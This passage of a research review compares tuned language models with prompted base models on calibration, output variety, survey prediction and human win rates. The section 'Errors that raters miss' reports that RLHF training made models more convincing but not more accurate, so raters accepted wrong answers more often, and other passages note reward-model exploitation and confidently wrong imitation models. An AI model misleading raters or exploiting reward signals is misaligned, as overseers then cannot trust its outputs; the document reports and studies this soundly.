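The published counts omit one comparison in each row, but this doesn't change the pattern. The tuned models could still use examples when the task required a familiar skill, but had more trouble when the examples had to change what the models would otherwise predict.

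Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot response a particular person would prefer, which is close to what developers tune these models for. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, tuning raised Gemma's accuracy from 38.0% to 44.6% but lowered Qwen's from 52.0% to 46.3%. People's tastes in chatbot responses probably overlap a lot, so a model that has learnt the typical preference can do fairly well without using the examples.

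Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three possible causes: tuning gives models very strong expectations, concentrates too much on tasks with one right answer, or overfits to particular benchmarks. The tuned models were the developers' own releases, so the comparison covers whatever post-training each company used and can't show which step caused the problem.

### Accuracy and confidence

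Accuracy measures only how often a model's top choice matches the person's answer. Sorensen and colleagues also measured loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that answer. Loss is much higher when a model is nearly certain of a wrong answer than when it is wrong but unsure.

On tasks with a fixed set of answers, tuning increased the loss in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it increased the loss in 11 comparisons, made no significant difference in 11 and reduced it in 3. On tasks with free-text answers, tuned models did worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in 2.

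Tuning can raise a model's loss sharply while barely changing its accuracy. When Gemma predicted individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its average loss from 1.50 to 4.10. A loss of 1.50 corresponds to giving the right answer a 22% probability, and a loss of 4.10 to less than 2%. When the tuned model was wrong, it had usually given the right answer almost no probability.

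Calibration measures this more directly. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are right. On the same survey, the average difference between Gemma's confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.5 percentage points before tuning to 22.3 after. Calibration got worse for Gemma and Qwen on all five test datasets. However, Llama's tuned version was better calibrated than its base version on four of the five, so post-training does not always make models overconfident.

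Someone who needs only a best guess will often lose little by using a tuned model, even if it is badly calibrated. But poor calibration will make an assistant that should ask about unclear requests go ahead without asking too often.

### A different training target

Sorensen and colleagues tested another kind of tuning, which they call Spectrum Tuning, and found that it did not make models less steerable. Prompting a base model is therefore not necessarily the best approach to these tasks.

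Spectrum Tuning trains a base model on sequences from part of Spectrum Suite. Each sequence describes a task and then gives many examples in random order, usually from the same person or source. The model is trained to predict only the outputs of these examples. It has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible answers in the right proportions. For each later output, it does best by using the earlier examples. Ordinary instruction tuning usually shows the model one good response to a request, so it does less to teach the model to spread its probability this way or to use earlier examples.

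The researchers tested the trained models on tasks from sources left out of training. On multiple-choice tasks, the trained models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy did not change significantly in 10 of the 15, rose in 3 and fell in 2. Training therefore mainly improved the models' estimates of how likely each answer was, rather than the number of correct answers. On free-text tasks, the trained models mostly matched their base models.

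Averages across the three model families help show where the gains came from. The table gives loss relative to that of Spectrum Tuning. The third column gives the distance between the model's probabilities and a target distribution, usually of people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Loss | Distance from target | Distinct valid outputs, description only | Distinct valid outputs, description and three examples |
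|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Developer's tuned version | 2.62 | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Base with Spectrum Tuning | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| The same with a tenth of the data | 1.03 | 0.086 | 21.8 | 40.8 |
| The same format, general-ability data | 1.03 | 0.111 | 12.7 | 39.5 |
| Developer's tuned version with Spectrum Tuning | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 | 45.2 |

The models in the fourth and fifth rows were trained on equal amounts of data. General-ability data reduced the loss on multiple-choice tasks just as much as data on human variation did, so much of that improvement must have come from practice with the format, in which the model sees a series of examples and predicts only the outputs. The data on human variation mattered more for matching whole distributions and for producing varied outputs.

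The last row is relevant to whether instruction tuning destroys a model's ability to follow unfamiliar examples. After Spectrum Tuning, the developers' tuned models recovered nearly all of what they had lost compared with their base versions, and they did better than the base models on most of these measures. The ability may have remained latent in the tuned models, but Spectrum Tuning used about 38,800 sequences, enough that it could have retaught some of it.

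Sorensen and colleagues found that models trained with Spectrum Tuning performed about as well as the base model on general tests and worse than the developers' tuned versions, so they can't replace ordinary assistants.

### Variety in what models write

The last two columns of the table show a related loss, in the variety of outputs. Lake and colleagues had found that tuned models gave less varied answers to controversial questions. Sorensen and colleagues measured this effect on 22 tasks that have many possible answers and whose outputs a program can check for validity. They had each model generate 100 outputs per task and counted the distinct valid ones.

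The developers' tuned models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time but often repeated themselves. Given only a description of the task, the tuned Gemma and Qwen averaged five or six different valid answers in 100 attempts. Without examples, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid, but they repeated themselves much less. With three examples, the base models gave more than twice as many different valid answers as the tuned models. A tuned model is therefore more dependable for getting one usable answer, but a base model prompted with examples may be better for generating a long list of story ideas.

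Variety also depends on temperature, so the researchers repeated the test at eight temperatures from 0.5 to 10. Spectrum Tuning still produced the largest number of distinct valid outputs when each model was run at its best temperature.

People also judged whether Gemma's responses to open-ended requests were valid, without rating how good they were. The base model, given four examples of a chat, wrote fewer valid responses than the tuned version but more distinct ones. Spectrum Tuning improved on this for one set of 100 requests but made no significant difference on another. Many requests in that second set had exact requirements, such as a five-word answer, and the model often ignored them.

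### Predicting individual raters

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) combined Spectrum Tuning with examples from each rater. LeWiDi, short for Learning With Disagreements, is a competition in which systems predict how particular people labelled a text and how the labels were distributed across a group. The four datasets in the 2025 edition covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions are paraphrases, and whether one statement follows from another.

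Their system started from the 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3. They applied an early version of Spectrum Tuning, then tuned a separate copy on each dataset's training ratings, grouped by rater. When the model predicted a new label, its prompt also included about 16 to 35 of that rater's earlier labels, depending on the dataset. The system won both tasks overall, although other teams did better on some datasets.

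Sorensen and Choi then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows the error in predicting individual raters' answers. For irony and entailment, the error is the share of wrong answers, and for the other two tasks it is the average distance from the rater's score.

| System | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
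| Only one example from the rater | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No tuning on the dataset | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No Spectrum Tuning | 0.303 | 0.157 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Base model with examples, no tuning | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Larger base model (27B) with examples | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.246 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

On paraphrase and entailment, a base model prompted with examples did about as well as the full system. These datasets each had only four raters, around 1,500 training ratings and 50 test items, so there was little to learn from and small differences in performance aren't meaningful. Tuning on the dataset clearly helped for irony and sarcasm, where the datasets had 506 and 872 raters. On irony, the prompted base model did slightly worse than always choosing the most frequent label. Spectrum Tuning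 significantly improved the full system only on irony.

The examples remained important after all this tuning. Reducing them to one made the system significantly worse in seven of the eight comparisons across both tasks. The most informative result came from the paraphrase dataset, where the model's error nearly doubled without the examples. This happened even though the prompt included an identifier for the rater, and the model had trained on hundreds of that person's ratings under the same identifier. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar using fictional celebrities: a model used facts in its prompt more readily than facts from its training.

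Raters' demographic details, by contrast, helped only slightly on irony and not significantly elsewhere. Sorensen and Choi think that tuning on the dataset taught the model how a typical rater judges these texts and how to use examples of a rater's judgments. The examples then supplied information about the individual rater that tuning on other people's ratings could not.

These results favor the use of examples more than the 2024 emotion studies did, but the two are hard to compare directly. Sorensen and Choi predicted individuals' responses instead of combined labels, and they tuned their model specifically to use examples. They also did not repeat the emotion tests, so examples in an ordinary prompt might still affect a newer assistant as little as they affected GPT-3.5.

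### Predicting survey answers

Predicting survey results often means estimating how a group will split across the possible answers, so the right answer is a distribution. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and tuning on this task in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. A typical item asked how people in the southern United States would judge the chances that a woman will lose a job or promotion to a less qualified man. The model had to give a probability for each answer, from "very likely" to "very unlikely".

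The researchers tuned base models on about 3,200 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Each question came with the answers of 22 groups, which gave about 70,000 pairs of a question and a group. They then tested the models on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions from other Pew surveys. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability the prediction misplaces and how far along the answer scale that probability would have to move to match the group's actual answers.

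| Average distance from people's answers | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt without examples | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Prompt with five examples | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| After tuning | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |

Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.178, and a new sample of the same people would score about 0.031. Suh and colleagues report that tuning reduced the distance by 32 to 46% compared with the best alternatives. The figures in the table show a reduction of 32 to 40% compared with the best prompt for the same model. The tuned models also remained ahead on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

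The few-shot prompts were not a strong baseline. Predictions were worse with five examples than with none, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the prompt format required the model to write its answer as structured data. The tuned models also had thousands of times as many examples. Even a random quarter of the training data, which produced 72 to 78% of the improvement, would be far too much to fit in a prompt.

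The smallest Llama model's results for unfamiliar groups are more revealing. Its training data included no age groups, but tuning closed about 45% of the gap between the prompted model's score and the best achievable score for them, almost the same as for groups it had trained on. The model's knowledge of how older and younger Americans differ must have come largely from pretraining. Some of the gain could reflect better predictions about Americans in general, so the researchers also checked whether the model distinguished between groups. People with similar levels of education tend to give similar answers. The tuned model's predictions showed this pattern, although it had trained on only two of the six education groups, while the prompted base model's did not. This supports OpenAI's view that tuning can bring out knowledge that a prompt does not, at least for prompts of this quality.

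Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, looked at ordinary instruction tuning across a much wider range of questions. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other judgements. For each question, a model had to predict how a group of people had answered. The basic formula for the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's prediction and U gives every answer the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 80% of people choose the first of two options. An even guess is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 70% is off by 10, so it scores 67. The researchers actually divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the basic formula gives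 extreme scores when people are almost evenly split.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. Among large models, tuned versions generally beat their base versions. For example, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. Among smaller models, the base versions often did better.

Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models, grouping the questions by how much people disagreed about the answer. They measured disagreement by entropy, on a scale from 0 (everyone gave the same answer) to 1 (an even split). Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at about 0.8 and became a loss beyond that. The correlation between disagreement and benefit was −0.94.

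They also estimated that tuning lowered performance by making the models' predictions less spread out, and that its other effects together raised performance. On average, the loss was 1.74 points and the gain was 6.46, probably because tuned models follow the instructions better. Tuning can therefore improve a model overall and still make it worse at questions on which people disagree.

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers tuned on data from psychology experiments. It kept more of the base model's ability to predict divided opinions than a general-purpose tuned version did, but its overall score was lower, at 8.5 compared with 16.6. Both improved on the base model.

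How researchers read a model's answer affects all these comparisons. Hu and colleagues took base models' predictions from the probabilities they gave to each option, but asked tuned models to state percentages in words. They found that tuned models' stated percentages were consistently much more accurate than their probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues used probabilities for both kinds of model when they measured the match with people's answers, which probably exaggerates how much ability tuned models have lost. A tuned model that gives nearly the same opinion every time may still be able to estimate, when asked directly, how many people would disagree.

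## What human preference ratings show about capability

Most of the evidence that tuning does better than prompting on open-ended tasks consists of win rates, which measure how often raters prefer one system's responses to another's. Researchers can calculate a win rate without an answer key, which makes it useful for stories, advice and summaries. But it doesn't show how much better the preferred responses are or why raters prefer them. If raters made no mistakes, a system whose responses were always very slightly better than another's would have a win rate of 100%. One whose responses were far better on half of all requests and equally good on the rest would have a win rate of only 75%, counting each tie as half a win.

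InstructGPT's 71% win rate against a prompted GPT-3 could therefore reflect new abilities, more reliable use of old ones, or a more pleasing manner.

### A win rate as the best of several attempts

Tuning may make a model's first response about as good as the best of several responses from the base model. This would raise the win rate without producing any response that the base model could not write.

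Suppose a tuned model's response is exactly as good as the best of n responses from the base model, and raters compare it with one further response from the base model. That makes n + 1 draws from the same source, each equally likely to be the best. The single draw is the best one time in n + 1, and the tuned model wins the rest of the time:

win rate = n / (n + 1)

Raters also make mistakes. If they pick the better response with probability q, and perfect raters would report a win rate of p, the observed win rate is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). The table gives the value of n that matches each of InstructGPT's results.

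| Observed win rate | n with perfect raters | n with raters who are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 71%, against GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 85%, against plain GPT-3 | 5.7 | 15 |

Prompted GPT-3 might therefore have done about as well as InstructGPT if raters had seen only the best of three or four of its responses. The larger figures are very imprecise. The 85% has a margin of error of three points, so the n in the last column could be anything from 9 to 39.

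The 90% is also only an assumption. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Two raters who are each independently right with probability q agree q² + (1 − q)² of the time, so 72.6% agreement implies that q is about 84%. The 71% would then correspond to the best of about four responses. But raters who are right 84% of the time could not produce a win rate of 85% even for a system that was always better. This simple model's most likely mistake is treating every pair as equally hard to judge. Labellers would seldom disagree that a story is a better reply to a request for a story than a list of further story assignments.

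Agreement is no higher in some newer work. In *HREF* (2024), which used carefully screened raters with university degrees, agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% depending on the kind of task. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes.

This doesn't prove that tuning only selects among existing responses, because every win rate between 50% and 100% corresponds to some n. If tuning taught a model to answer 42% of requests in a way the base model never could, and changed nothing else, the tuned model would win on those requests and on half of the remaining 58%, which also gives a 71% win rate. Researchers have to look at the base model's better attempts to tell the two cases apart.

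### What best-of-n experiments have found

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses, a reward model trained on human judgements scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This tests whether using human judgements to select among responses is enough to improve what the user sees, without changing the weights of the model that writes them.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports an early test of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web and quote what it found. The paper compares a version of Sparrow tuned by reinforcement learning with Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter base model, prompted to act as an assistant. When an answer to a factual question came with a quotation, raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The last column in the table is the product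 of the other two.

| System | Answers with a quotation | Of those, plausible and supported | All factual questions with a supported answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted base model, one attempt | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted base model, best of 8 | 88% | 71% | 62% |
| Tuned model, best of 2 | 87% | 68% | 59% |
| Tuned model, best of 8 | 84% | 78% | 66% |

With eight attempts, the prompted base model did about as well on this measure as the tuned model with two. When both had eight attempts, the tuned model was slightly ahead, but the margins of error on the ratings are two to four points. Selecting from more attempts therefore closed most of the gap. Tuning had a clearer advantage when people tried to provoke the chatbot into breaking its rules, because the tuned models broke them less often.

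*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested a context-distilled model with 52 billion parameters, which is close to a prompted base model. The researchers chose the best response from 1, 4, 16 or 64 attempts, and crowdworkers rated the model more highly as the number of attempts rose. Anthropic's models tuned on human feedback did about as well as the best of 64, or better. The researchers call this a very rough comparison, because the models came from different stages of their work. If it is even approximately right, tuning produced a very large gain in reliability, although choosing one response in 64 takes only six bits of information per request.

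A newer paper, *Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025), used a model judge to compare instruction-tuned models with their base versions, with a selector choosing among each base model's responses. When the selector was a reward model, this approach nearly matched tuning for Qwen2.5-7B, whose base version won 45.3% of comparisons (50% would mean equal quality), but not for Llama-3.1-8B, whose base version won only 31.6%. Qwen may have done better because its developers used more instruction data in pretraining, which would improve the responses available for selection.

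Zhang and colleagues also built a much smaller selector, with fewer than 500,000 parameters, that uses the internal states a model computes while generating text. It raised Qwen's win rate to 46.3%. In mathematics and coding tests with already tuned models, it did about as well as reward models with billions of parameters. A model therefore seems to already contain much of the information needed to tell its better responses from its worse ones.

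Power sampling, the method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), uses no reward model. It raises the probability of each whole response to a power and rescales the results, which makes probable responses more common. If three possible responses have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, a power of 4 raises the first to 61%. Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on AlpacaEval. But they had trained the reinforcement learning model on mathematics, not preferences, so its lower AlpacaEval score is not evidence about preference tuning.

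Later studies are less favourable to power sampling. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that Qwen3-8B-Base solved 76.0% of a set of mathematics problems with ordinary sampling, 78.5% with power sampling and 89.3% after reinforcement learning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that power sampling beats low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task reasonably well. In *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), picking the most probable of 32 responses was consistently worse than power sampling. A base model's own probabilities are evidently a limited guide to quality, so human judgements can add to them.

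Sampling more responses does not always improve the one a reward model selects. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if the reward model has flaws, a larger n in best-of-n sampling makes it easier to find a response that exploits them. A failure of best-of-n may therefore come from the reward model rather than the language model.

### Raters who also supplied the training data

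The labellers who judged InstructGPT came from the group whose rankings were used to train it. They may have been rewarding their own preferences, such as a liking for cautious answers, which other people would not share.

OpenAI tested whether the preference for InstructGPT was specific to the labellers who supplied its training data by hiring a second group who had supplied none. The second group also strongly preferred every InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 baselines. In a separate test, OpenAI divided the original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so only about an eighth of the reward models' advantage over guessing was specific to the labellers who had supplied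 the data.

This answers the narrow objection well. It is weaker against the broader worry that all the raters had similar tastes, because the second group came from the same two vendors. Both groups also had to infer what each customer wanted, since neither had written the prompts. The developers called the check preliminary.

A similar overlap can arise when reward models replace human raters. For example, Anthropic's own reward model scored the assistant trained on a base model's labels.

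### Length, format and confidence

A long answer can look more thorough than a short one, and raters in a hurry may rate it higher for that reason. If the training data contain this bias, tuning will make responses longer, and new raters with the same bias will prefer the longer responses.

Evaluators can correct for length statistically. A simple version assumes that

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × (difference in length)

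where P is the probability that the rater prefers the tuned model's response. The evaluator estimates a and b from many comparisons, then works out what P would be if the lengths were equal. As an illustration, a win rate of 71% corresponds to a value of 0.9 on the left-hand side. If length accounted for 0.5 of this, the remaining 0.4 would correspond to a win rate of 60%.

AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a length-controlled win rate. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses it because it matches human votes on Chatbot Arena better than other versions do. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports win rates that are not corrected for length. Instead, the model judge was instructed not to prefer an answer merely because it is longer, though a judge may not follow that instruction perfectly.

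Correcting ratings for length does not correct for other features of style, such as headings, lists and a confident tone, which may also influence raters.

### Preferred models that did not improve on tests

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how much style can raise a model's human ratings. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

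The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style almost completely. In the table, the match between two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt is the closest one could expect.

| Feature of the response | LLaMA before tuning | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
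| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

But the imitation models' test scores did not improve. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before tuning and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation also did not help on tests of general knowledge or coding. One imitation model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in the same confident format as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

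Part of the fall on Natural Questions may come from format. The test accepts only exact matches, and Gudibande and colleagues suspect that this conflicts with the conversational tuning data. The crowdworkers may also have judged correctly, since many everyday requests need little specialised knowledge and the researchers had removed coding prompts, which crowdworkers could not check reliably. Even so, the result shows that two models can receive nearly equal ratings from crowdworkers while differing greatly in ability.

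The study also fits the idea that tuning mainly elicits abilities a model already has, since test scores rose with larger base models but not with more imitation data. Targeted data was an exception, because adding 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test raised the larger LLaMA model's score from 20 to 27.

Preference tuning can produce a similar mismatch between ratings and capability. Crowdworkers rated Bai and colleagues' tuned models highly, and these models did better than their base models on most tests when neither had examples. But the researchers had hoped that a helpful model with no examples would match its base model with several, and found that they were "very far" from this. Even on TruthfulQA, tuning closed slightly less than half of the gap. On a coding test, a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful assistant often improved the base code model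 more than preference tuning did.

*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) gives more recent evidence that a model's win rate can fall while an ability improves. Its method scales down the changes that instruction tuning made to a model, producing a partly tuned version. Scaling them down to some degree made models better at using examples in a prompt but generally lowered their AlpacaEval win rates. Those win rates were corrected for response length, so length alone does not explain the conflict.

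### Errors that raters miss

Models trained to imitate another model learn its confident manner. A model tuned on human ratings could learn something more harmful, which is to make mistakes that raters fail to notice, because training rewards any response they accept.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, then compared these verdicts with the right answers. The tasks were questions about long passages and programming problems. Training with human feedback made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. After this training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Such raters would give the tuned model a higher win rate even though its ability had not improved.

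People with an hour to run the programs would have caught more of the mistakes. But ordinary preference ratings are usually quick too, so the time limits are fairly realistic.

Trust and accuracy rose together in tests of Sparrow. Its developers checked facts themselves and rated 44% of the claims in conversations with the prompted base model as true, compared with 63% in conversations with Sparrow. The share of participants who called the chatbot trustworthy rose from 54% to 69%. But Sparrow could search the web and the base model in this comparison could not, so the improvement did not necessarily come from tuning. The developers also knew the project well and checked only 100 conversations with each system.

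### Model judges

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced human raters with language models, which are much cheaper. Model raters don't have the same time limit, but they are still biased towards style. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 rated the imitation models much as the crowdworkers did, though it preferred ChatGPT's own responses slightly more than they did.

A judge may also favour responses that resemble its own, as GPT-4 may have done with URIAL's. A model tuned on GPT-4's output could gain the same advantage, so the bias can help either side of a comparison between tuning and prompting. The bias most disadvantages a base model prompted without examples.

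A reward model's scores are also unreliable for evaluating models trained against it. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores greatly overestimated how much crowdworkers would like the tuned models. Much of the error arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from those the reward model had scored during training. The reward model was also less accurate when both responses had high scores, as they do when good systems are compared.

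*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini to compare each tuned model with its base model on AlpacaEval's 805 requests. Both models always pick the most probable next token. The paper presents the result as the gain from preference tuning alone. But Zhao and colleagues found that base models are more sensitive to decoding settings than tuned models, so this setting may have put the base models at a disadvantage.

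### Where style is part of the task

Style is sometimes part of what makes a response useful, so subtracting everything that looks like style from a preference gain would be a mistake. Someone who asks for a more polite version of a letter is asking for a change of style. A large part of the requests from OpenAI's customers were for stories and advertisements, whose value depends on how people respond to them. Even in a factual answer, a clear list may save the reader time.

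If the goal is to produce responses that people find useful, a higher win rate among suitable raters is a real improvement. Gudibande and colleagues accept this about their imitation models, which followed instructions far better than the base models and produced less toxic text. A company choosing a model for its customers has good reason to act on such results.

The manner of responding that raters prefer in a tuned model can already be latent in the base model, as URIAL's success with prompting alone suggests. A preference for the tuned model over a base model without such a prompt shows that this manner is worth having, but not that users need tuning to get it.

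### Measuring ability apart from presentation

Researchers could remove differences in style before anyone rates the responses. A human or machine editor would rewrite both models' responses in the same format and at a similar length without changing what they claim. If the tuned model kept its lead, its content must have been better. The editor might correct mistakes by accident, so someone would have to compare the rewritten versions with the originals. Rewriting has an advantage over a statistical correction, which can penalise a response that is longer because it covers more of what the user asked about. But it would be a poor test for poetry, where content and style can't be clearly separated.

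Expert raters with enough time to check responses would catch errors that crowdworkers miss. Sparrow's developers describe a workable procedure in which raters first rate each claim against outside sources, without seeing the model's evidence, and then judge whether that evidence supports the claim. Quick and careful ratings of the same responses would be especially informative. If the tuned model won 71% of the quick comparisons but 60% of the careful ones, much of its lead would have disappeared under checking. Gudibande and colleagues also recommend harder prompts, since easy requests leave little room for a more capable model to do better.

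The most direct evidence would come from how well responses work when people use them. Researchers could randomly assign requests to a tuned model or a well-prompted base model, then measure the results. For a program, they could record whether it still worked a month later, and for a draft letter, how much the sender had to change. For a summary, they could test whether readers can answer questions about the original article without having seen it. These measurements take more work and time than asking people to pick the better of two responses. They also do not suit tasks such as writing jokes, where the outcome is the reader's reaction and an immediate rating measures it well.
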